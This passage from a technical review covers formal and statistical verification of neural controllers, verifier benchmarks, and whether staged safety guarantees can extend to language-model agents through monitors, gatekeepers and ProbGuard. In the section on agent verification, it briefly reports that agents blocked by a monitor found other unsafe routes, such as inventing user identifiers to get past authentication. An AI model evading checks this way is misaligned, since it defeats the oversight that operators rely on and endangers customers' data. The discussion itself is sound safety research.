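Both methods look for states where a policy is unreliable and train on them, but their guarantees differ a lot. Curcio and colleagues fix the failure limit at 1% and expand the region as long as some policy meets that limit. Prashant and Easwaran keep the set of possible starting states fixed and report the failure probability they find, with no step that rejects a retrained policy. Their upper bound of 15% is too high for most safety purposes. Too few samples can't be the main reason the bound is so high, since 1,000 runs without a failure would have given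 a bound of about 0.7% at 99.9% confidence. Their task was harder in one respect, because the policies had to work from images. They also assume that all initial states are safe and that the policy will encounter the same distribution of trajectories in use as in the tests.

### From the simulator to the robot

The sampling distribution matters most when the policy is used outside the simulator. If no scenario is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulator, a 1% limit on the failure rate in the simulator implies a 10% limit in reality. If reality includes situations that the simulator never produces, the certificate gives no limit on the real failure rate.

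Curcio and colleagues ran their policies on a real cartpole and a real quadrotor without further training. On the cartpole, the version trained with sensor and motor noise settled within 1.8 seconds from all three starting positions, even with a powerful fan blowing at it, whereas the linear controller took 19 to 20 seconds without the fan. Both neural policies flew the quadrotor through a series of waypoints in a 4 × 4 × 2.5 metre cage. The linear controller failed when the fan was on.

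These results are encouraging, but a few flights can't confirm a failure rate of at most 1%. Even at 95% confidence, that would take 299 flights without a failure. Policies from the first stage, which had passed their tests on the original region, did much worse. The one trained without noise could not stabilise the cartpole, and neither version completed the quadrotor course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer and that its size indicates how ready a policy is. However, the final policies had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a larger region from that of more training.

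A follow-up study gives more reason to doubt that region size measures readiness. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) used the same curriculum and 1% settings to train very small networks. Some policies were purely neural, and others added a neural correction to a linear controller. For the quadrotor at 50 decisions per second, the combined policies passed at all five network sizes, and their regions grew by 94% of the possible amount on average. The purely neural ones passed at three sizes and reached 82%. On the real drone, the best purely neural policy completed the course, while the best combined policy crashed at both 50 and 100 decisions per second.

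Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which depends on an inaccurate model of the drone. In the manufacturer's simulator, where the mismatch was small, the combined policy outperformed the purely neural one. The random noise used in training averaged zero, so training with it could not prepare a policy for a model that was consistently wrong in one direction.

### Testing on data from the real system

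Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, trains each candidate policy in simulation but tests it only on real data that the current, safe policy collects. If the current policy takes an action with probability 0.2 and the candidate would take it with probability 0.4, that step gets a weight of 2. Multiplying the weights along a trajectory gives an estimate of the safety cost the candidate would have had, without running it. A poor simulator produces candidates that are harder to certify, but it can't invalidate the test.

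The weights limit how far one update can move the policy. If each of ten steps has a weight of 2, a single trajectory counts 1,024 times, and the estimate becomes useless unless the dataset is huge. Candidates therefore have to stay close to the current policy, and Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as the main limitation. Their guarantee also covers only the average cost, so individual runs of a certified policy may still exceed the limit.

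Tests of Dejavu used three benchmarks, with 20 training runs on each and a second simulator standing in for the real system. The method kept the share of runs with an unsafe policy within its lifetime budget of 10%, of which 2.5% covered the initial policy. It also earned more reward than the other safe methods. The theory assumes that the real system's dynamics never change, but a robot's dynamics would eventually change as its parts wear.

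## How the cost of checking grows with the size of the system

Proofs, unlike statistical tests, tend to take more computation when a system has more state dimensions. The total computation for proofs also depends on the size of the network and how often the check has to be repeated. Staged training mainly increases the number of repetitions.

### More state dimensions

A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10⁴ points in two dimensions, 10¹² in six and 10²⁴ in twelve. A computer that checks a billion points per second would need about 17 minutes for the six-dimensional grid and about 32 million years for the twelve-dimensional one.

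Branch and bound is less wasteful than a grid because it splits a region only where the bounds are too loose. Even so, the times Li and colleagues measured rise about as steeply as the grid's size. Their verifier took 3 to 4 seconds for each two-dimensional system and 76,443 seconds (21 hours) for the four-dimensional cartpole. That is about 20,000 times as long for two more dimensions, while the grid would grow 10,000-fold. Their only six-dimensional proof showed that a quadrotor cannot leave one particular set. It covered just a thin band of states and still took 209,504 seconds (2.4 days). If a full proof in six dimensions were another 20,000 times harder than the cartpole's, it would take almost 50 years. This is only a rough guide, because the systems differ in more than their number of dimensions.

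α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than the older solver dReal, which needed between 2 minutes and 11 hours for the same two-dimensional systems. But if each extra dimension multiplies the time by about 140, as the cartpole result suggests, two extra dimensions would more than cancel even a 10,000-fold speed-up.

Some six-dimensional problems are much easier than this. The 2026 verification competition included 80 problems about the stability of a two-dimensional quadrotor, which has six state dimensions. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all of them, with an average time limit of about 27 seconds. The networks came from Shi and colleagues' certified training method, which trains on the verifier's own bounds. A small ReLU network also replaced the quadrotor's real dynamics, and each problem covered only the states where V lies between two values. The problems were still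 not trivial, since two other tools found most of the counterexamples but completed none of the 68 proofs.

### Larger networks

Verifiers can often handle images, which have thousands of dimensions, because the set of allowed changes is tiny and the verifier can split on the network's ReLU units instead of on pixels. A ReLU unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the set behaves like a linear function and needs no splitting. If the sign can change for k units, the verifier may have to check up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a million for 20 units and 10¹⁵ for 50. The number of these undecided units therefore matters more than the number of weights.

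The competition's results fit this. The competition included 3,618 problems on 553 networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 in the main track. The organisers normally allowed six hours for a whole set of problems, so most problems had a time limit of between 20 seconds and 20 minutes.

| Problem set | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
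| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, the largest network, had a perfect score, while the vision transformers, with about 2,000 times fewer parameters, had the lowest. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, which presumably leaves nearly all units decided. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets also exclude images that simple bounds could settle, so they are harder than a random sample would be. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

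Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, the problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN often takes less than three seconds.

Much of the remaining work is splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes linear bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Another problem set uses a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are undecided, making the same property harder to prove. Training could in principle do the reverse and leave fewer units undecided.

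A limit on verification time can also make a more robust network look worse. Kaulen, who helped to organise the competition, trained six image classifiers for certified robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without an answer. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, a standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and 6.6% of its checks timed out. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and 14.3% of its checks timed out. If all the unfinished checks had succeeded, the wider network would have had the higher certified accuracy, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

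### When a verifier is wrong

The competition's wrong answers were concentrated in a few problem sets. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result was on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results were on a set of sentence classifiers.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than any other tool, but this result is hard to interpret. The problems' proposers had removed most images with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets of problems. Its transformer score may be genuine, but the 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the safer figure to rely on.

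The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results and solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Having no incorrect results on 3,373 problems is good evidence that the code is sound but doesn't prove it, and few people are likely to have read all of the code.

### Fitting a network in memory

A verifier must hold the network's weights and the matrices that describe its bounds in memory, and for a large network these may not fit on one graphics processor (GPU). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods from the training of large models to spread this memory load across GPUs, and tests them on two GPUs.

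Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the bound matrices across GPUs. The largest network tested had about a billion weights in a single hidden layer, and splitting it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The test computed bounds for this network but did not prove any property of it. The bounds also became looser in deeper networks, because the method uses simple interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds. The final bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly for a two-layer digit classifier, but a lower bound for a six-layer one was off by as much as 792. That bound is still sound, but it is too loose to prove that one class scores higher than another.

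Fully sharded data parallelism stores part of each layer's weights on each GPU and assembles the full layer only when it is needed. Sharding left the bounds identical to the last bit. It reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% for wide networks, but only when the verifier did no splitting.

When α,β-CROWN splits a problem into pieces, the weights take up little of the memory. For every piece, it stores adjustable slopes for the lines that bound each undecided unit. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights between GPUs didn't save memory. The most impressive property that Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved with divided weights concerned a CIFAR-100 classifier, but it could also be proved on a single GPU with slightly less memory.

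More hardware makes it possible to compute bounds for larger networks, but a proof also needs those bounds to be tight. If they aren't, the verifier has to split the problem into subproblems, and in the worst case each undecided unit doubles the work. A thousand times as many GPUs could then handle only about ten more undecided units in the same time.

### Why transformers are harder

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are hard to check for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. Similar products made Li and colleagues' continuous-time proofs difficult.

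Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier needs a linear upper bound on xy. Both x and y are valid bounds. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.1, the product is 0.09, so y is a tight bound and x is a loose one; if the values are reversed, x is the tighter bound. The smaller of the two is always at least as good as either, but it isn't linear, and carrying every combination of choices through the network would take exponential time.

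An earlier method always used the same one of the two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two bounds as (1 − α)x + αy, which is a valid linear bound for any α between 0 and 1. They adjust α for each product by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or the improvement stops.

The new method was tested on ten models that classify the sentiment of reviews: transformers with one to six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT. The guarantee covers changes of up to some radius in the numerical representation of one word in a sentence. With six layers, the new method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier one did. With one layer, the two methods differed little, since loose bounds have less chance to build up.

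The improvement takes a lot of computation. For six-layer models on one of the two data sets, finding the largest certifiable radius took an average of 973 seconds, up from 11 with the earlier method. A one-layer model took about 6 seconds. The models also use a simplified form of normalisation, as do the vision transformers in the competition. These results are progress, but the guarantee is very narrow because it covers only a small change to one word in a review that the model classifies.

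### Reusing a proof after retraining

To keep a guarantee during training, each new controller must be checked before it takes over. At 4 seconds per check, 100 expansions of a two-dimensional region would take less than 7 minutes to verify. At 21 hours per check, as for the cartpole, 100 expansions would take almost three months, and checking after each of 10,000 weight updates would take about 24 years.

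Most updates are small, so the new proof may resemble the old one. Take the earlier example network, y = a − b with a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x), where splitting the inputs at 0 and 0.5 proved that y never exceeds 1.5. Suppose training changes the output to y = a − 0.9b. The bounds still prove this limit on the first two pieces. On the third, they only prove that y is at most 2 − 0.45 = 1.55, so the verifier splits that piece once more and succeeds. Starting from the old pieces takes five bound calculations. Starting from scratch takes seven, because the verifier must first compute bounds for larger pieces that turn out to need splitting.

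*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) automates this idea in a tool called IVAN. It keeps the tree of splits from the old proof, removes splits that did not help, and uses the result to help verify the updated network. This was up to 43 times as fast as starting over, but the average was 2.4 times (a geometric mean). On the ACAS Xu networks, the average was 3.8 times. A 2.4-fold speed-up would cut the three months of checks for the cartpole to about five weeks.

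Reusing an old proof helps less as the update gets larger. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that keeps the verdict for each piece of an old proof where possible. If an update changes the network's behaviour substantially, many verdicts no longer apply, and the search may even take longer. In the example, a change to y = a − 0.4b would let y reach 1.6 at x = 1. The property would then be false, so no part of the old proof could be used to establish it. Thousands of small updates between two stages can easily add up to a large one.

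Proofs are much easier to reuse if the weights stay fixed. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) speeds up verification by sharing parts of proofs between related properties of one unchanged network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also relied on fixed weights when they extended their certified square ring by ring.

Leaving a margin sometimes makes a new check unnecessary. If the limit in the example had been 1.6 instead of 1.5, the original proof would have had 0.1 to spare. Since b is at most 1, changing its weight by up to 0.1 changes y by at most 0.1, so the property would still hold. In a deep network, the effect of an update is harder to bound, and the margin would have to cover all the updates since the last proof.

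### Whether stages reduce the work

If the time to check a region is proportional to its volume, checking it in stages takes as long in total as checking the final region once, even if every old proof stays valid and each stage covers only the new part. The new part also makes up more of the region as the number of dimensions grows. When the width grows in ten equal steps, the last step adds 19% of the final volume in two dimensions, 47% in six, and more than half in seven or more.

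If retraining invalidates all the earlier proofs, each stage has to check its whole region again. All the checks together then take 3.85 times as much work as the last check in two dimensions, but only 1.98 times as much in six, because the early regions are much smaller relative to the last one. Repeated checks therefore add less work in high dimensions than the number of stages suggests, provided that each stage succeeds at the first attempt. The last check is still as large as the full problem, so the earlier stages don't make it feasible if it wasn't already.

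The better argument for stages is that they could produce a network that is easier to verify. Training can have this effect. Among Kaulen's classifiers, only 1.3% of checks timed out for the networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, compared with 6.6% and 14.3% for those trained at 2/255. Training at the larger radius usually produces much tighter bounds, which help with a set of changes that would otherwise be harder to verify. Shi and colleagues' quick quadrotor proof also relied on small boxes whose bounds training had already tightened.

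Neither result shows that growing the scope was responsible. Shi and colleagues kept their outer region fixed, and Kaulen did not compare different schedules for raising ε. A direct test would train two networks to the same final scope, one in stages and one on the full scope from the start, and compare how long they take to verify. For many systems, the second network might fail to train, which would be a reason to use stages. But the stages would then be helping with training, without making the final proof any faster.

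### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A correct proof over the real numbers may not apply to the program that runs, because the program uses floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use as an activation function. Over the real numbers, this function never decreases as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

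Errors of this size can add up over the millions of operations a network performs. The result also depends on the order of the operations, because in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Two programs that run the same network may therefore give slightly different outputs. According to Manino and colleagues, these differences are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs.

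The competition also faced this problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a constraint, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample", and both could count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified which software evaluates each counterexample and required its input to meet the constraints exactly. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but a borderline case could still get a different verdict on other software.

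One solution is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. A more practical approach is to include rounding errors in the bounds, as the neural network verifier PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

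A proof that assumes real-number arithmetic needs a margin to cover rounding errors, and the size of that margin depends on the hardware. If engineers verify a controller in 32-bit arithmetic and then install it on a chip that uses 8-bit numbers, the rounding errors will be far larger and the weights will change, so they would have to verify the converted network too.

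## Whether staged guarantees can extend to language models and agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing files or paying a bill, and receives each result before choosing the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Expanding a guarantee in stages would require at least a small initial guarantee.

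### What could grow, and from where

Each part of the general loop has a rough counterpart for an agent:

| Ingredient | Pendulum | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safe set | Small angles and speeds | A few actions that someone can undo |
| Direction of growth | More starting states | More tasks, more tools, longer work without a check |
| Property | Returns upright | Harms nobody |
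| Check | Proof over a region | Mostly tests and monitoring |

The direction of growth is the easiest part to define. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an "autonomy envelope" with three parts: the agent's level of autonomy, the tools and actions it may use, and the number of steps it may take before a checkpoint. An operator could let an agent read files, then edit them, then send messages, while gradually allowing more steps between checkpoints. Bensalem and colleagues require the envelope to shrink when conditions get worse, but they give no rule for how much evidence would justify enlarging it.

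Longer tasks need much stronger evidence that each step is safe. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm at each step, the total risk is about 1% over 10 steps, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. To keep the total at 1% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step would have to be about 100 times lower.

The initial safe set is harder to define for language models and agents. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the learner could try an unusual action only if the controller could still bring the pendulum back. For an agent that edits files under version control, the equivalent is undoing the edit, but sending an email can't be undone. Even an agent with no tools isn't clearly safe, because someone may act on its advice.

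### No agreed statement of harm

"Returns upright" is easy to write as a formula. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample formula for harm. It requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the AI controller acts and someone is harmed who would not have been if the controller had done nothing.

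This is precise, but people probably wouldn't agree to it. Suppose an AI dispatcher reroutes ambulances and saves ten people, but one person dies who would have lived under the old routes. The event has occurred, and the ten lives saved don't offset it. In a large city, almost any change to the routes would eventually alter who gets hurt, so a useful dispatcher could hardly ever pass. A formula that compared total harm would let the dispatcher pass, but it would also permit sacrificing one person to save two others.

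Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification from validation in *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from an international conference. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof can be used only for verification.

Translating an agreed requirement into formal language can also introduce errors. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, the language model GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but these errors are dangerous even if they are rare, because a verifier that checks the wrong formula can correctly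 report that it found no violation.

### No model of the world and no measure of nearness

The pendulum's controller had a rough physical model and a bound on that model's error. But an agent's next state may depend on how a stranger answers an email, and no one can model that with a trustworthy error bound.

The earlier methods also relied on a measure of distance. A Lipschitz margin extended a check at one grid point to the states around it, and the perturbation radius ε defined which images a classifier's guarantee covered. Texts have no comparable measure. "Pay Anna £100" and "Pay Anna £1000" differ by one character, while two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. Bensalem and colleagues note that existing methods can certify a radius for random changes to a prompt's tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), but these radii don't reflect whether two plans mean the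 same thing.

One could instead limit how fast a model's output may change as the numerical representation of the text changes. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue that training with such limits reduces accuracy and yields certificates too weak to be worth it. They say the limits become looser with every layer and prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a transformer needs to pick out one relevant word among many.

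### Counting the texts

Without a notion of nearness between texts, a result for one text implies nothing about any other. If a verifier can only send texts to a model and read the replies, it may need a very large number of queries to establish that a property holds for every text of up to n tokens. With a vocabulary of |Σ| tokens, there are on the order of |Σ|ⁿ such texts, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that in the worst case the verifier has to try all of them. A model might satisfy the property on every text but one, and a verifier that skipped that text could not distinguish this model from one that always satisfies the property.

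At a billion queries per second, checking every three-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about a day and a half. Checking every ten-token text, the length of a short sentence, would take around 3 × 10³⁰ years.

The argument applies only to verifiers that treat the model as a black box. A verifier that uses the weights can cover many inputs with a single calculation, though for transformers such proofs have so far covered little more than small changes to one word. Random testing also avoids checking every input, but it estimates the failure rate for one distribution of prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts outside it.

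### Verifying a finite abstraction instead

Agarwal and colleagues propose verifying a weighted automaton, a simpler object that imitates the model. It has finitely many states, and each token moves it between states with certain weights. The automaton computes the weight of a text by multiplying the weights along each path through the states and adding the products over all paths. Although the automaton is finite, it can cover texts of any length. For example, if one state means "not logged in" and another means "logged in", a program can confirm that no payment is possible from the first state by checking its outgoing transitions, however long the conversation has been.

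To build the automaton, they first rewrite the attention calculation of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. They then fill in a large table called a Hankel matrix. Each row stands for the beginning of a text and each column for an ending, and each entry is the network's output on the two joined. If the matrix has rank r, an automaton with r states can reproduce the outputs exactly. If the rank is too high, a standard matrix approximation gives a smaller automaton whose outputs are only approximate.

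The table's rows and columns include every text up to a cut-off length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a cut-off of two tokens, the table would already have more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, so building the abstraction requires the enumeration it was meant to avoid. Raising the cut-off would be a natural way to grow the scope in stages, but each additional token makes the table 50,000 times as long and as wide. The approach therefore seems practical only for tiny vocabularies, at least in this form.

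They also offer a statistical test of whether a model's distribution over texts is within a distance ε of an automaton's. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts. Even if the test gives the right answer, the probability of a given kind of text may differ between the two by up to ε/2. With ε = 0.02, the automaton might never produce a forbidden text while the model does so 1% of the time, which is 100 times the limit in Dalrymple's sample formula.

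### ProbGuard: predicting violations from recorded runs

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a much coarser abstraction, which makes it feasible for real agents. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard records runs of the agent, counts the moves between states and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

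(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero for moves that are possible but haven't occurred yet. If a state has three possible successors and none of 30 recorded moves led to danger, the estimate for danger is 1/33, or 3%.

While the agent works, a model checker computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and Wei tested both on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

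| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. The robot had to stop to keep risk very low, and it then completed about one task in ten.

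Wang and Wei also applied the method to a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no alarms on safe runs and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard raised an alarm on every safe run.

The formal guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Wang and Wei calculate that this takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, they calculate between 185 and 1,016, using a simpler estimate that omits the added 1. They used 30 runs per task or scenario. By the formula that Galesloot and colleagues used for their shields, 30 runs estimate a single probability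 only to within about 25 percentage points. The experiments are therefore evidence that the monitor is useful, and Wang and Wei say they did not aim to certify the learned models.

Some gaps would remain even with more runs. The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant, so it doesn't cover a hazard that the expert left out, such as a child in the kitchen. The chain also describes the agent as it behaved during the recordings, but a warning changes what the agent does next.

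ProbGuard could still serve as the check in a staged scheme. The operator would record short, supervised runs and allow longer ones once the estimates are accurate enough. Each new tool would need new runs, because the chain has no counts for states the agent has never visited. The number of possible states also doubles with each yes-or-no fact added, from 32 with five facts to about a million with 20.

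### What verification of agents covers today

Most of the verified properties in Dantas and colleagues' survey concern the order of actions or the structure of a workflow. AgentProof checks a workflow's graph before the agent runs. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule about human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it needs the graph in advance, and most deployed agents plan while they run. Agent-C enforces rules such as "authenticate before reading customer data" while the model generates its next action. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks because Agent-C replaced forbidden actions with permitted ones.

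Verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software task may take hundreds. Blocking individual unsafe actions also doesn't make the whole task safe. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, and the verifier tax rests on that one study.

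The strongest guarantees available now are about the software around the model. If a payment program refuses any amount above £50, a proof of that limit holds whatever the model writes, even after an update to the model. The operator could raise the limit in stages and prove each new version. An agent could still make a hundred payments of £49, or pay the wrong person, so the property is much narrower than "harms nobody". Guarantees about the model's own behaviour are less durable. Bensalem and colleagues note that anyone who replaces the model must estimate failure probabilities again from new runs.

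### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more ambitious programme that combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. ARIA's programme turned this into a workflow around a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only within agreed limits.

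In Dalrymple's plan, language models help experts write the world model and the specification in a form that people can audit. Other models, possibly far more capable than humans, search for a proof. A small, formally verified program then checks the proof and would reject a faulty one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The proof must show that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some limit p, whereas ordinary tests cover only the prompts that the testers tried.

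The plan also includes a version that checks actions one at a time. Before each action, a verifier must prove that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterward. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and it can do so safely because the verifier proved this before the previous action. The guarantee therefore holds from step to step without a proof about the main AI system, however complicated that system is. It does require a backup that works, and there may be none once an agent has done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

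### World models verified as they learn

A fixed world model would soon be out of date in an open environment. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an agent learn its world model and verify it at the same time. This proposal comes closest to a general version of a guarantee during training.

The acceptance rule comes from a method called safe policy improvement. The agent keeps every world model that is still consistent with its data, and accepts a new policy only if that policy is certifiably better under all of them. Delgrange's running example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, but it has rarely been there and the model doesn't account for the forklifts. A verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified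 until the robot has enough data. The certificate would cover the parts of the warehouse where the model is reliable, and would expand as the model becomes reliable in more of them.

Language models would help when something unexpected happens, such as a blocked corridor. The language model would write a small program describing the new situation, a model checker would test it against the specification, and the language model would revise it in response to counterexamples. This can show that the robot's plan is safe in the warehouse the program describes, but not that the program matches the real warehouse. Delgrange wants to use continually updated error estimates to check the match.

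Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments. Existing methods for safe policy improvement need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Current estimates of a world model's error also often assume a fixed data distribution, but a learning agent changes that distribution whenever its behaviour changes.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. It originally had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that use those tools, and applications such as balancing electricity grids. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire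 most of the required skills without a dedicated team. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for applications to physical systems as well. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available had proved false. The agency had planned to show that powerful models were safer to deploy behind a gatekeeper than through a general chat service, but by then chat services already offered such models.

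The revised plan for *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026 by Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, moves £18 million from machine learning to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. One reason Ammann gives is that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, for example with verified software for critical infrastructure.

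The new plan still expands in stages. Ammann wants to move from isolated examples to verified components and whole systems, and from pure software to systems with physical and learned parts. However, the cancelled part included training AI systems to be easier to certify, and its suggested methods included counterexamples and shields. Better general-purpose models may well write proofs without special funding. It is less obvious that anyone will train those models to be verifiable by default, since users don't ask for it.

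### Objections and replies

Alfonseca and colleagues argue from computability theory, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, disputes popular summaries that take this to mean nobody can build a complex AI system without unintended consequences. That reading would also cast doubt on the established field of formal verification. Computability theory shows that no single procedure can decide such questions for every possible program, but engineers need a proof for only one program, and they can design that program with the proof in mind.

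Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that three strict definitions conflict. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A puzzle in the style of Alan Turing shows how such a conflict can arise. A program asks the AI whether the program itself will ever stop. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever, and if it answers no or "don't know", the program stops. Either definite answer would be false, so a safe AI has to say "don't know". A person who trusts the AI can therefore work out that the program stops, which the AI could not say.

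This rules out a system that is never wrong and always at least as able as a person, but it allows a useful system that sometimes declines to answer. Sound verifiers already work that way, since they may fail to prove true statements.

The practical objections seem stronger. Biology has no complete set of rules for deriving what a molecule will do in a body, and no one can measure the starting conditions of the real world precisely enough for a long chain of deductions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one class of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because so much about DNA and RNA is still unknown.

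Dalrymple partly accepts this. The plan targets applications that scientists already understand in principle, that don't depend too sensitively on starting conditions, and that are difficult mainly because they have many parts. World models may include ranges of possibilities, and monitors would look for signs that reality has departed from the model. These are sensible answers for an electricity grid, but they don't help much with a general-purpose agent, whose tasks its designers cannot list in advance.

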